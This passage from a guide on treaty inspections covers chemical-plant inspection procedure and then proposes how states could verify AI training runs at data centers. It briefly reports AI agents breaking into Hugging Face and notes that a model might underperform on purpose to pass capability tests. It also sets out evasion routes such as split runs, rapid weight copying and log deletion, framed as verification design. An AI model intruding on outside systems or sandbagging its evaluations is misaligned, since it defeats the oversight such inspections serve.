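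## Time limits, findings and the inspected state's comments

Once the inspectors have seen the plant, its records and any samples, they have to write up their findings before they leave. The escorts have to decide whether to give them more time, check the draft for mistakes and secrets, and prepare the state's comments on the final report.

### How long an inspection can last

Inspections are limited to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site and 24 at a Schedule 3 site or OCPF, not counting the briefing or the preliminary findings. With three hours for the briefing and 24 for the findings, a Schedule 2 visit can take 123 hours and an OCPF visit 51. The Convention sets no maximum for Schedule 1 facilities.

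Inspectors spend far fewer hours inspecting than the time limit allows. They could ask to work around the clock, but the UK government tells companies that inspectors try to keep to the plant's normal hours. If a 24-hour inspection starts at 10 a.m. at a plant that works from 9 to 5, the inspectors get seven hours on the first day and one on the second. British officials ask companies to serve lunch on site partly for this reason.

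### When to agree to an extension

Under paragraph 59 of Part II of the Verification Annex, inspectors can stay longer only if the state's representative agrees. In the United States, the host team's leader must consult the company before deciding, according to BIS. The OPCW's report form for OCPFs has a line for extensions requested and granted, so officials in The Hague may be able to see a refusal.

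The escort should ask which question is still open and what the inspectors need to answer it. Suppose an OCPF inspection has an hour left, and the only person with the key to a workshop is two hours away. The escort should agree to three more hours. Otherwise, the inspectors would have to report that they never saw inside the workshop, and if they needed to see it to rule out Schedule 1 production, this could leave an uncertainty.

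An escort has better grounds to refuse an extension if Schedule 2 inspectors want another day to read batch sheets when the material balance already adds up and they can't name anything still unclear. Even then, offering them two hours with sheets of their choice would be a small burden on the company. If the company caused the delay, the escort should nearly always agree to the extension, because the state must not hinder the inspectors.

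Some questions can't be settled even with an extension. For example, if a missing record is at a supplier's office abroad and will take a week to arrive, the inspectors should list the question as pending, and the state can send the record with its comments.

Sometimes the inspectors themselves can't stay longer. In 2024 the OPCW ran 54 sequential missions, in which a team goes from one inspection to another on the same trip, and 12 of them crossed a border. A long extension at the first site could make the team late for the second. Escorts should ask on arrival whether another inspection follows and, if it does, deal with difficult requests early.

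### Checking the preliminary findings

After the inspection ends, the inspectors have 24 hours to go through their preliminary findings in a meeting with the escorts and the company. The Chemical Weapons Convention (Part II, paragraph 60) requires the inspectors to provide the findings in writing, with a list of samples and copies of the data and other material they will take away.

The OCPF form puts each declared figure next to the one the inspectors verified. It also has sections on pending issues, incidents and the state's cooperation, and annexes for the buildings they entered, the people they interviewed and the equipment they used.

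In the UK, the inspectors first show officials and the company a draft, and both can suggest changes. The records officer should check every figure against the originals, while the technical adviser reads the descriptions of the plant. Small mistakes are easy to miss. The form uses GMT, for example, so an inspector who copies times from a wall clock during the British summer will be an hour out.

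The escort can ask the inspectors to remove secrets that are irrelevant to compliance, because paragraph 62 allows only relevant facts in the final report. In the earlier example of the confidential pigment process, the report could say that the roof filter catches dust from a dryer, without giving the dryer's temperature. But the escort should not ask the inspectors to leave out that they examined only one of the six drums, because readers would then think they had checked more than they did.

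The inspection team's leader signs the findings, and the state's representative countersigns. The countersignature shows only that the representative has taken notice of the contents. A representative who disagrees should still sign and put the objection in the annex for the state's comments. Refusing to sign would not remove the finding, and the inspectors might record the refusal as poor cooperation.

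Before the British version becomes final, the company also has to agree on its classification, which determines how the OPCW stores and handles that version. The UK government recommends using the same classification as the declaration. But the report may reveal more about the plant than the declaration did, so a company with a sensitive process should consider whether the report needs more protection. The form also has separate classifications for samples, interviews and records that leave the site.

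### The final report and the state's comments

Back in The Hague, the team leader discusses the findings with supervisors and may then change the report. Inspectors who disagree with their colleagues can attach their own observations.

| Days after the inspection | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Deadline for the meeting on the preliminary findings |
| 10 | Deadline for the final report, which goes to the state immediately |
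| About 19 to 21 | Earliest deadline for a US company's comments, if it receives the report on day 10 |
| 30 | Deadline for the report and the state's comments to reach the Director-General |

The UK government says the final report usually arrives within two weeks, so it may sometimes miss the ten-day deadline. Officials and the company should compare the report with the preliminary findings line by line. If it contains a new problem, the national authority should ask the Secretariat what changed.

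The Convention lets the inspected state comment in writing "immediately", and the OPCW annexes the comments to the report. The comments don't replace the inspectors' findings, so a comment is most useful when it identifies the sentence it disputes, gives the correct fact and attaches the record that proves it. British officials and companies can also suggest amendments to the final report, but they seldom do.

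BIS gives American companies at least seven working days to comment, and considers their comments "to the extent possible" when it writes the official response. Seven working days take nine to eleven calendar days if there is no public holiday. Officials then have about ten days left to prepare the state's comments if the report arrived on day 10, or about six if it arrived on day 14. A company that disagreed with the preliminary findings should therefore draft its comments before the report arrives.

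BIS later sends a letter listing anything the company still has to do, such as amending its declaration. Within 90 days, the company must also report what the inspection cost it.

### The three grades of finding

British guidance describes three grades for the differences that inspectors find.

| Grade | Example | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Further information | The declaration gives the wrong address for the site | The company usually corrects it in its next declaration |
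| Issue requiring further attention | A plant doing declarable work is missing from the declaration | The company and the national authority correct the declaration and resubmit it |
| Uncertainty | The company has too few records for a material balance | The Director-General asks the state for clarification |

The guidance gives no figure for a serious error, so the boundary between the two lower grades is unclear. The dye company in the earlier example left out three of about 60 tonnes, an error of 5 percent that could fall into either grade.

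The preliminary findings list pending issues without grading them. According to the instructions on the OCPF form, the Secretariat grades the issues when it prepares the final report, but the team leader may tell the state orally that one could become an "issue requiring further attention" or an "uncertainty". The escort should ask for the leader's view during the final meeting, because the company may still be able to find a missing record or give access to another room.

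Only an uncertainty automatically starts the formal follow-up in Part II of the Verification Annex. The Director-General must ask the state for clarification, as he must when its cooperation was inadequate. The state might then produce the missing batch sheets and settle the matter. If it can't remove the uncertainty, or if the facts suggest a breach of the Convention, the Director-General must inform the Executive Council "without delay". Part II sets no deadline for the clarification, so a state could exchange letters with the Secretariat for months before the Council hears anything.

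### How often each grade occurs

Inspectors asked for further information in 54 percent of industry inspections in 2024. Issues requiring further attention are much rarer, as the table shows. It combines the OPCW's 2024 figures with those in OPCW (2013, 2014, 2016, 2017, 2018, 2019).

| Year | Industry inspections | Inspections with an issue requiring further attention | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
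| 2012 | 219 | 19 | 8.7% |
| 2013 | 229 | Up to 23 | Up to 10.0% |
| 2015 | 241 | 10 | 4.1% |
| 2016 | 241 | 19 | 7.9% |
| 2017 | 241 | 23 | 9.5% |
| 2018 | 241 | Up to 13 | Up to 5.4% |
| 2024 | 200 | 11 | 5.5% |

The 2012 and 2013 totals count sites rather than inspections. The issue counts for 2013 and 2018 include any issues at chemical weapons sites, so the industry figures may be lower.

The overall share probably understates the risk for some companies. The UK government says these issues usually occur at Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites, which received 52 inspections in 2024. If all 11 issues that year came from those sites, about one in five of their inspections raised an issue.

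Uncertainties are very rare. The OPCW recorded none in 2012 or 2024 and two in 2013. The 2013 count included weapons sites as well as industry, so at most two of the roughly 650 industry inspections in those three years ended in an uncertainty. A single year without any is weaker evidence, because even if one inspection in 100 ended in an uncertainty on average, a year with 200 inspections would have about a 13 percent chance of recording none.

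### What a low count shows

The most favorable explanation is that declared plants nearly always comply. The many requests for further information show that inspectors are willing to report even minor faults.

Routine inspections can't show that a whole country complies. In 2015 a working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board pointed out that inspectors can assess whether a declaration is correct but have no way under the Convention to assess whether it is complete. They may notice an undeclared plant at a site they visit, but they won't find one at an undeclared site, where a government with a secret weapons program has strong reason to put it.

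Most clean results also depend on records and what inspectors could see. Inspectors took samples in only six industry inspections in 2024, down from 11 in 2015. They could therefore report no uncertainty for a violator with convincing records and a clean plant, but might report one for an honest company that lost its records in a flood.

Good preparation can also keep the number of uncertainties low, because they come from missing records and insufficient access, and a prepared company can provide the records and access inspectors need. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reports that all five British inspections in 2025 ended without unresolved issues, and that the OPCW acknowledged "first-class co-operation" at every site. The department is describing inspections it hosted itself, but its account is consistent with the global figures.

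Preparation is unlikely to be the only factor. The share of inspections with an issue requiring further attention more than doubled between 2015 and 2017, and companies probably didn't become that much worse at preparing in two years. The OPCW's choice of sites may have mattered more. Comparing first inspections with later ones at the same sites would better test the effect of preparation, since managers should be better prepared for the later ones.

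A more worrying possibility is that inspectors soften their reports in negotiation with the host. The host comments on the draft, the leader may discuss the likely grade only orally, and outsiders can't see what changed because the final report is confidential. Both sides also have a motive, since an uncertainty embarrasses the state in front of all the other members and the Secretariat avoids a dispute by choosing a lower grade.

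The OPCW said it had met the mandated aims at every inspection in 2013, although two inspections that year ended with uncertainties. The states concerned may have resolved these before the OPCW published its figures. Still, a statement that inspectors met all their aims does not mean that they had no serious doubts.

Other evidence also suggests that softening is not widespread. The Secretariat grades the findings in The Hague, without the escorts present, and inspectors can attach a dissenting view. Inspectors also keep reporting issues that require states to resubmit their declarations, although hosts would presumably try to bargain those issues away too. None of the published figures show that a host negotiated an uncertainty down to a lower grade.

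On this evidence, compliance at the inspected sites and good preparation are the more likely explanations, but the published totals can't rule out some softening of findings. The OPCW could check for this by publishing how many pending issues appear in each year's preliminary findings and how the final report graded each one, without naming any company. If inspectors regularly left plants with serious questions unresolved and the final reports graded none of them as uncertainties, member states could ask the Secretariat to explain why.

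## What inspectors would have to establish at an AI site

As of early December 2026, states do not appear to have agreed on any AI inspections like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention. On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) reports that they will set up working groups but mentions no inspections. A state preparing for AI inspections has to start from published proposals and the access outsiders already get to AI developers.

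### Outsiders who already have access

| Arrangement | Who gets access | What they can examine | Binding on the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission and experts it appoints | General-purpose models, including source code | Yes |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models | Internal systems, from company offices and computers | Anthropic volunteered |
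| OpenAI's assessments | Four research organizations | Selected models, code, data and records | OpenAI volunteered and agreed terms with each |
| White House accord | Auditors the companies hire | Whether models work as intended | No |
| Government testing | US and British institutes | Models before and after release | No |

In none of these arrangements does one state check another, so there is no host state and no escort team.

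Only the European Commission can compel a developer to cooperate. Its powers under the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026 and cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The Commission can evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, according to its *Article 92* page. It can also request access through a programming interface or other technical means. The rules for using these powers came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. An earlier draft of the rules also mentioned model weights and hosting infrastructure, the law firm CMS reported. But access to a model is different from a right to enter a data center and count its chips.

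According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission's AI Office began in late August with letters asking some developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring, and more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests.

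METR has deeper access at Anthropic. Its staff can see roughly what the company's own risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction. Other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

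Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company may not be able to publish. An AI treaty would require states to declare much the same information, so developers would want strict confidentiality rules before supplying it.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. It offered them model checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with its researchers, depending on the assessment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons such as security, and choose which employees Apollo talks to. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo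 can establish it independently. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

These terms would be too weak for a treaty inspection. OPCW inspectors can ask to interview anyone who works at a facility, and a state that doubts a rival's honesty would not let the rival choose who is interviewed.

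Even with good access, inspectors need time to examine what they are given. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI model host Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, although they considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than human researchers'. Inspectors with the four days allowed at a Schedule 2 site would have the same problem, so their mandate would have to be limited to narrow questions.

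The White House accord, signed on 29 September 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, according to The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion*. But the accord mostly states what the companies "believe" each of them "should" do, and Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that it is not legally binding. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

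Government institutes also depend on voluntary agreements. The American and British institutes first tested a model together in 2024, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. In 2025 the American institute got early access to an OpenAI agent and later found two security flaws in it (OpenAI, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025). Private evaluators run similar tests. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through a programming interface and could read its raw reasoning, but OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication.

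Such tests can show what a model does, but they don't show which chips trained it or whether the developer has an undeclared model. They may also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Inspectors would therefore need evidence of the training itself.

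### How developers train a model, and the traces it leaves

A model begins as a huge set of random numbers called weights. Developers feed it text broken into short pieces called tokens. Thousands of chips calculate the model's prediction of each next token, measure the error and adjust the weights to reduce it. Developers then usually train the model further, for example through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks.

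A common rule of thumb estimates the computation in the first stage, for a model that uses all its weights on every token:

**computation ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens**

Training a model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. On 50,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, the run would last about 35 days.

A training run of that size leaves traces in several places. The chips, cooling equipment and electricity supply are the hardest to hide. Power meters show when the chips were busy but not what they were doing, since answering customers' questions can use as much power as training.

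The scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, records who started each job, when, and on how many chips. The training program logs the model's errors and the tokens processed. Developers also keep the code and data, and save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights, so they can restart after a fault. Reinforcement learning also produces transcripts of the model's attempts at tasks and the scores it received.

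Together, these traces are much stronger evidence than any one of them. To go undetected, a false scheduler log would have to match the power readings, the checkpoint dates and the size of the finished model. But the developer controls nearly all of these records, so inspectors would want some outside evidence, such as the electricity company's bills and the chip supplier's invoices.

### Proposals for inspecting AI sites

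Published proposals for site inspections focus on chips, which a developer can't delete. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would require states to gather their AI chips in declared facilities, where inspectors could confirm that the chips were present and check what they were doing. According to the commentary, this should be straightforward for large data centers, because intelligence agencies probably know where they are, but smaller ones would need more domestic oversight. One precedent it cites is START I, the 1991 nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years.

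Inspectors would then have to check that the chips stayed in place. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data center, which they consider highly feasible within two years. Inspectors would probably install their own cameras facing the chips to show whether anyone removed, added or modified them.

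Undeclared sites are a harder problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests looking for them with suppliers' records and satellite images, including infrared ones, and then inspecting suspect places. It also suggests checking the design of data centers, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear facilities, which could help rule out hidden rooms full of chips.

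Inspections of suspect sites would resemble challenge inspections. An AI treaty that relied on such inspections would need a way to start them without a public accusation, or states might hesitate to use them.

To protect trade secrets, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would limit trial inspections to the largest clusters. Inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, the cabinets that hold them, to see whether anyone had tampered with remote monitoring devices. Like random selective access at a chemical plant, this would work best against large violations. If the operator has tampered with 20 of 1,000 racks, inspectors who check 50 have about a 65 percent chance of picking at least one of the 20. If it has tampered with only one rack, the chance of picking it is 5 percent.

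The proposal is attractive to a host because inspectors would see very little of the developer's work. But it depends on monitoring devices that reliably record what the chips do. Without them, inspectors could confirm that the racks were intact and the chips were there, but not how the chips had been used.

### Turning the chemical aims into questions about AI

A treaty could adapt the three aims of chemical inspections:

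1. Are the declared chips and training runs accurate?
2. Has the developer carried out a prohibited run?
3. Has anyone diverted declared computing capacity to a prohibited purpose?

Inspectors could not answer these questions without precise rules. Suppose a treaty required states to declare every run above 10²⁵ operations and banned runs above 10²⁶. The 35-day run in the example would be legal if the state declared it. Another 24 days on the same chips would take it over the limit.

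The developer might also stop after 35 days, copy the weights to another data center and train the model for 35 more. Each run would be below the limit, but their total would exceed it. The treaty should therefore count all the computation that went into a set of weights, wherever and whenever it took place.

The first question is closest to ordinary inspection work, since inspectors can count chips and compare logs with the declaration. The second is harder to answer than at a chemical plant, where unusual air filters or protective equipment can point to illegal production. At an AI site, a prohibited run can use the same building, chips and staff as a permitted one, so inspectors would have to rely mainly on records, the saved weights and an account of how the chips were used over time.

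To answer the third question, inspectors would check whether the declared uses are plausible. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that claims to use $1 billion worth of computing for weather simulations. Small gaps matter too, because ten percent of the example cluster's capacity over a year is about 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for a second run as large as the declared one. Unlike a chemical, unused computing time leaves no stock that inspectors can count.

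The table suggests what a state might declare and how inspectors could check it.

| Declaration | Evidence | What could still mislead inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Sites, buildings and operators | Design drawings, a tour, satellite images | An undeclared site elsewhere |
| Number and type of chips | Rack counts, serial numbers, supplier invoices, cameras | Chips bought secretly and kept elsewhere |
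| Large training runs | Scheduler logs, training logs, code, power readings | False logs, or one run declared as several |
| Models produced | Saved weights, tests of the model | Undeclared copies or versions |
| Other uses of the chips | Customer accounts, billing records, network traffic | A customer that is a front for the developer |

Scher and Thiergart warn that mixing old and new chips, or AI chips and other kinds, in the same data center can make some checks difficult. A declaration should therefore list each type of chip separately, with its location and power use.

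### Differences from a chemical plant

A violator can move or destroy software much faster than chemicals. At two bytes per weight, the model in the example takes up one terabyte. A connection carrying ten gigabits a second could copy it to another country in about 13 minutes, and deleting the original could take less. A violator could easily do both within the 48 hours' notice that a Schedule 2 site receives. Inspectors should give more weight to the chips and electricity bills, because 48 hours would not be enough to remove 50,000 chips unnoticed or to change months of bills.

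Copying also limits what inspectors can conclude from the weights they do find. Unlike a drum of thiodiglycol, a model can be in many places at once, so confirming that the declared copy is secure doesn't show that it is the only one.

Another difference is that many customers may share one data center. One company may own the building, another the chips, and a third may train its model there from an office in another country. The Convention defines a plant site as being under one operational control, a definition that would be difficult to apply here. If inspections covered the whole building, inspectors would get access to the computers of hospitals and banks that have nothing to do with the treaty. If inspections covered the developer instead, inspectors might have to visit several sites and an office to check one training run. The second approach fits the purpose better, but the data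 center's operator would still have to show that none of its other customers was carrying out a prohibited run.

The most basic difference is that states have no agreed list of what to prohibit for AI, whereas chemical inspectors can work from the Convention's schedules. The White House accord asks companies to make sure their AI tools don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This is a sensible aim, but it describes behavior rather than a physical item that an inspector could look for.

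An AI treaty could ban training runs above a certain size, particular training methods, or models with dangerous abilities. Size is the easiest to check, because inspectors can compare it with the number of chips and the hours they ran. But it is a crude measure of danger, and developers may learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation. A ban on training methods would require inspectors to read code, which is among a developer's most valuable secrets. A ban on abilities most directly addresses what people fear, but states would have to agree on the tests, and a model might pass them by performing below its real ability.

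A first treaty should probably limit the size of models and require tests only for the largest. It would also need a simple way to lower the limit as training methods improve.

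## Notice, entry and escorting at a data center

Published proposals describe what inspectors would do at a data center in more detail than what the host would do. The most practical guide, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), explains how American officials or accredited auditors could check that exported chips are where they should be. The company would first send its inventory, a map of its racks, its shipping records, and the names and credentials of everyone who would accompany the inspectors. The inspectors would then check a random sample of serial numbers, take photographs and write a report.

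The Bureau of Industry and Security escorts OPCW inspectors at American chemical plants, but it would oversee these checks as the inspector rather than the host. A host state would have to adapt its own procedure from the practice used for chemical inspections and from data centers' existing visitor rules.

| Step | What the host would do | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Order companies to preserve their data | New suggestion |
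| Boundary | Establish which halls and cages belong to the site | Adapted from the Convention |
| Entry | Check people and devices | Data center practice and the Convention |
| Server count | Open the racks that inspectors choose | Published proposals |
| Photographs | Take the pictures inspectors request | Adapted from the Convention |
| Escorting | Send an official who understands the hardware with each group | Adapted from the Convention |

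### Notice and the duty to preserve data

The 48 hours' notice that a Schedule 2 site gets would be too short for an operator to empty a large data center. Suppose a site has 12,500 servers in 1,250 racks, and a crew needs an hour to disconnect and remove each rack. Ten crews working without a break would need 125 hours. But one crew could remove 13 racks, about 1 percent of the total, in 13 hours. The operator can also stop a job in seconds and delete its logs in minutes.

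| Approach | What it makes harder | Main weakness | Burden on an honest host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short notice | Moving or replacing servers | Logs can disappear before inspectors land | Little time to find escorts and tell tenants |
| Duty to preserve data | Routine deletion, and excuses for missing records | A violator may ignore it | Extra storage |
| Continuous monitoring | Removing hardware or changing records between visits | Both sides have to trust the equipment | Foreign devices or staff at the site all year |

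*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends that inspections often take place at short notice and at random times to prevent cover-ups. This would work fairly well for hardware but would do little to protect logs, even if inspectors arrived within 12 hours.

Part II of the Verification Annex does not require a company to preserve its records from the moment notice arrives. An AI treaty could add this duty. Within the hour allowed for acknowledging the notice, the national authority would order the landlord, the cloud provider and the developer to stop deleting:

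- job schedules and training logs;
- saved models and versions of the code;
- records of network traffic;
- door logs and camera footage;
- inventories and repair records.

Camera footage is easy to lose by accident if no one suspends its automatic deletion. Equinix, which rents out space in shared data centers, records the door of each customer's cage around the clock but keeps the footage only for a set period, according to its *Security Installs and Deployments*.

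Jobs should keep running, because stopping a large cluster is expensive and the operator can record what was running when the notice arrived. Saving the weights of the one-terabyte model in the earlier example every hour for two days would take 48 terabytes of extra storage, which would cost little compared with stopping the cluster.

The duty to keep logs would help even though a company determined to hide a prohibited run would probably delete them. The missing logs would themselves be a breach, so inspectors would not have to prove what they contained.

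Inspectors would be better able to detect altered or deleted records if they already held a hash of each one, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the record. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes devices that capture the traffic between chips. The operator would keep the records and the other side would receive only the hashes, but it could later demand randomly chosen records. If the operator had deleted one, the inspectors would have a hash with no matching record.

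This system depends on continuous physical monitoring of the perimeter, the cabling, the people who enter and the devices they touch. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) would also make continuous monitoring the main safeguard, with on-site inspections as a backstop. It notes that 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Inspectors at a data center's gate could watch for racks in the same way, but they would not see a model being sent out over a fiber-optic cable.

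A first treaty could reasonably combine 24 hours' notice with an immediate duty to preserve data, and require continuous monitoring only at the largest sites. One crew could still remove 13 racks in those 24 hours, so the operator should also stop all hardware shipments, or film and record any it can't postpone.

### Boundaries and consent in a shared building

Suppose a landlord owns the building and runs its power, cooling and loading dock. A cloud provider leases two halls and owns the 12,500 servers in them. An AI developer in another country rents most of those servers. In a third hall, a bank and a hospital keep their own computers in locked cages.

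The Convention's test of operational control depends on who runs a site, not who owns it. At a data center, both the cloud provider and the developer meet that test, because the provider decides which servers to install and the developer decides what they compute.

The treaty should treat the cloud provider as the site's operator, because it can open the racks and show who used them. The developer would have a separate duty to produce its logs and code. Inspectors could also see the power supply, cooling and loading dock, which would count as common infrastructure. Equipment used by other customers, such as a bank or a hospital, would be outside the site.

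| Party | Can consent to | Cannot consent to |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Entry to shared areas, use of its power meters and camera footage | Opening a tenant's hall or cage |
| Cloud provider | Entry to its halls, opening racks, disclosure of inventories and job schedules | Disclosure of a customer's code or data |
| AI developer | Disclosure of its own code, logs and weights | Entry to the building |
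| Bank or hospital | Entry to its own cage | Entry to any other area |

If every company had to agree to an inspection, any one of them could stop it. The host state therefore needs legal power over each company. A British-style authorization, signed by a minister, could cover both halls and the shared areas in one document. The state could also require leases and cloud contracts to include consent to inspections, so that escorts don't have to find a tenant's lawyer outside working hours.

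The foreign developer is harder to compel. Its own government could order it to cooperate if that government had joined the AI treaty. If not, paragraph 20 of Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex offers a partial model. A member whose facility is in a non-member state must take "all necessary measures" to make inspection possible, and must show that it took them if it still cannot secure access. The AI treaty could similarly oblige the host state to make cloud providers rent chips only to customers who accept inspection.

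The bank's cage could also hide AI chips. Its electricity supply would help inspectors decide whether to look inside. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates ten megawatts with about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or one kilowatt per chip. A cage with a 50-kilowatt supply could run about 50 chips, so inspectors could normally leave it alone. If the supply were one megawatt, the escort should arrange a look inside.

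### Getting inspectors through the door

Data centers already have strict procedures for outsiders. At Equinix, visitors sign an access form and show photo identification that matches a list of names. First-time contacts also get a biometric scan, and one-time visitors get a temporary pass. Equinix's *Scheduling a Data Center Tour* limits tours to ten guests and two hours, and customers who want to lead their own tours need a guide certified by Equinix. Fordham University's *Data Center Visitor Sign In Out Policy* treats auditors as visitors, who need an escort and must log the purpose of their visit.

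Many of these rules suit an inspection. The door log, for example, gives both sides a record of who entered each hall and when. But a two-hour tour is far too short, and an access form may contain secrecy terms that conflict with the inspectors' duty to report. The national authority should agree on a different form with large operators in advance. It should also ask for temporary passes that don't require fingerprints, because inspectors with protections like those of diplomats shouldn't have to leave theirs with a company.

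Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors, on arrival, check the credentials of company representatives against those submitted earlier. They cite an American smuggling case in which one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. Escorts should make the same check before the inspectors land, since they too may be meeting the company's staff for the first time.

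### Refusing inspectors when few people have the skills

Few people can examine an AI cluster, and most of them can earn much more in other jobs than as inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers working on leading AI models.

Refusing whole nationalities would disrupt AI inspections more than it does chemical inspections. Suppose an AI inspectorate has 40 specialists, and China refuses the 14 Americans and eight people from countries allied with the United States. That leaves 18. If a third are traveling or on leave, only 12 are available. That might be enough for one large data center, but not for several on the same day.

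A host may have better reason to worry about an inspector's career than about their nationality. Someone who examines one developer's cluster could be working for a rival a year later. The treaty could ban inspectors from joining a competitor for two years after a visit, though this would make recruitment even harder. The treaty could also require each state to accept a minimum number of inspectors in every specialty.

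Unlike the Convention, an AI treaty could let a state accept an inspector for some tasks but not others, such as counting servers but not reading code. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that sensitive facilities might give foreign inspectors less physical access and rely more on automated checks. Cankaya suggests that the host could require inspectors of diverse backgrounds who watch one another. This would ease fears about a single spy without excluding a whole country.

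### Cameras, radios and memory cards

Escorts at chemical inspections check inspectors' equipment against an approved list. Cankaya assumes this check would not be enough between rival states, because neither side could trust a chip-based device made by the other, even after examining it. A cautious host would therefore keep most of the inspectors' electronics out of the server halls.

| Device | Risk in a server hall | Possible arrangement |
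|---|---|---|
| Camera | Hidden storage or a transmitter | The host supplies several identical cameras, and inspectors choose one |
| Radio | Data leaves the building unnoticed | The host provides a wired telephone to the inspectors' room |
| Laptop | Someone connects it to a server | It stays in the inspectors' locked room, under seal when not in use |
| Memory card | It carries away code or weights | The host limits its capacity, and each side keeps a copy of the contents |

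Data center inspections would need a new rule on radios, because paragraph 44 of Part II gives chemical inspectors the right to use their own two-way radios between members at the perimeter and the rest of the team.

Inspectors have reason to distrust a camera supplied by the host, because the host could have modified it to alter the pictures. If the host offers five sealed cameras, the inspectors could use one and take another apart. If the host had modified all five, the inspectors might find the modification in the one they took apart. If it had modified only one, they would have a one in five chance of using it. But they may not recognize a well-hidden modification, so they should also write down serial numbers by hand.

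The size of the camera's memory card matters more than at a chemical plant. Three hundred photographs of five megabytes each take up 1.5 gigabytes. A four-gigabyte card could hold them all, but only 0.4 percent of the weights of a one-terabyte model. Using a card that small protects the weights but not the source code, which takes up much less space.

Another option is to leave the equipment in the building. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme with special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and a separate data center that both sides have checked and can use for confidential calculations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also proposes monitoring devices that both sides have vetted. The host would have weeks to examine a device instead of a few hours at an airport. But someone would have to guard it between visits, and most of this equipment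 still needs development.

### What photographs of racks and cables reveal

A photograph of one serial number reveals very little, but a wide shot of a hall can show how many servers it holds, who made them, how the operator cools them and which customers rent them. It may also capture a password on a note or a diagram on a screen.

Cables can be more sensitive than the servers, which competitors can often buy. The number and type of cables indicate how quickly the chips exchange data and how the developer groups them for training. A saboteur could also use the cable layout to find a switch that hundreds of servers depend on.

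Cabling is relevant to an inspection because the draft treaty proposes limits on the connections between chips, to separate permitted use of finished models from prohibited training. Inspectors checking such a limit would have to see where the cables go. The escort could offer a simplified diagram and let the inspectors choose a few cables to trace from end to end. Staff would then photograph only the labels at each end, using a card to cover everything around them.

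Commercial rules on photography are stricter than the Convention's. Equinix restricts photography partly to keep its customers anonymous, and requires one of its technicians to be present for any pictures. EdgeConneX, another data center operator, lets visitors photograph only their own equipment, so inspectors could photograph nothing. National law would have to override such rules, but having the operator's technician take the pictures would respect the purpose of the rules.

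Avellar and Grunewald would let auditors take the photographs, record the time and location in each file, and upload them to a US government database. A company that wants an American export license may accept this. A rival state would probably refuse to put detailed pictures of its data centers online, and it should be able to insist on taking the photographs itself and keeping a copy.

### Who replaces the chemist

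At a chemical plant, the technical adviser can judge what a vessel could make and what a sample would reveal. No single specialist could do the same job at an AI site. The escort team would need:

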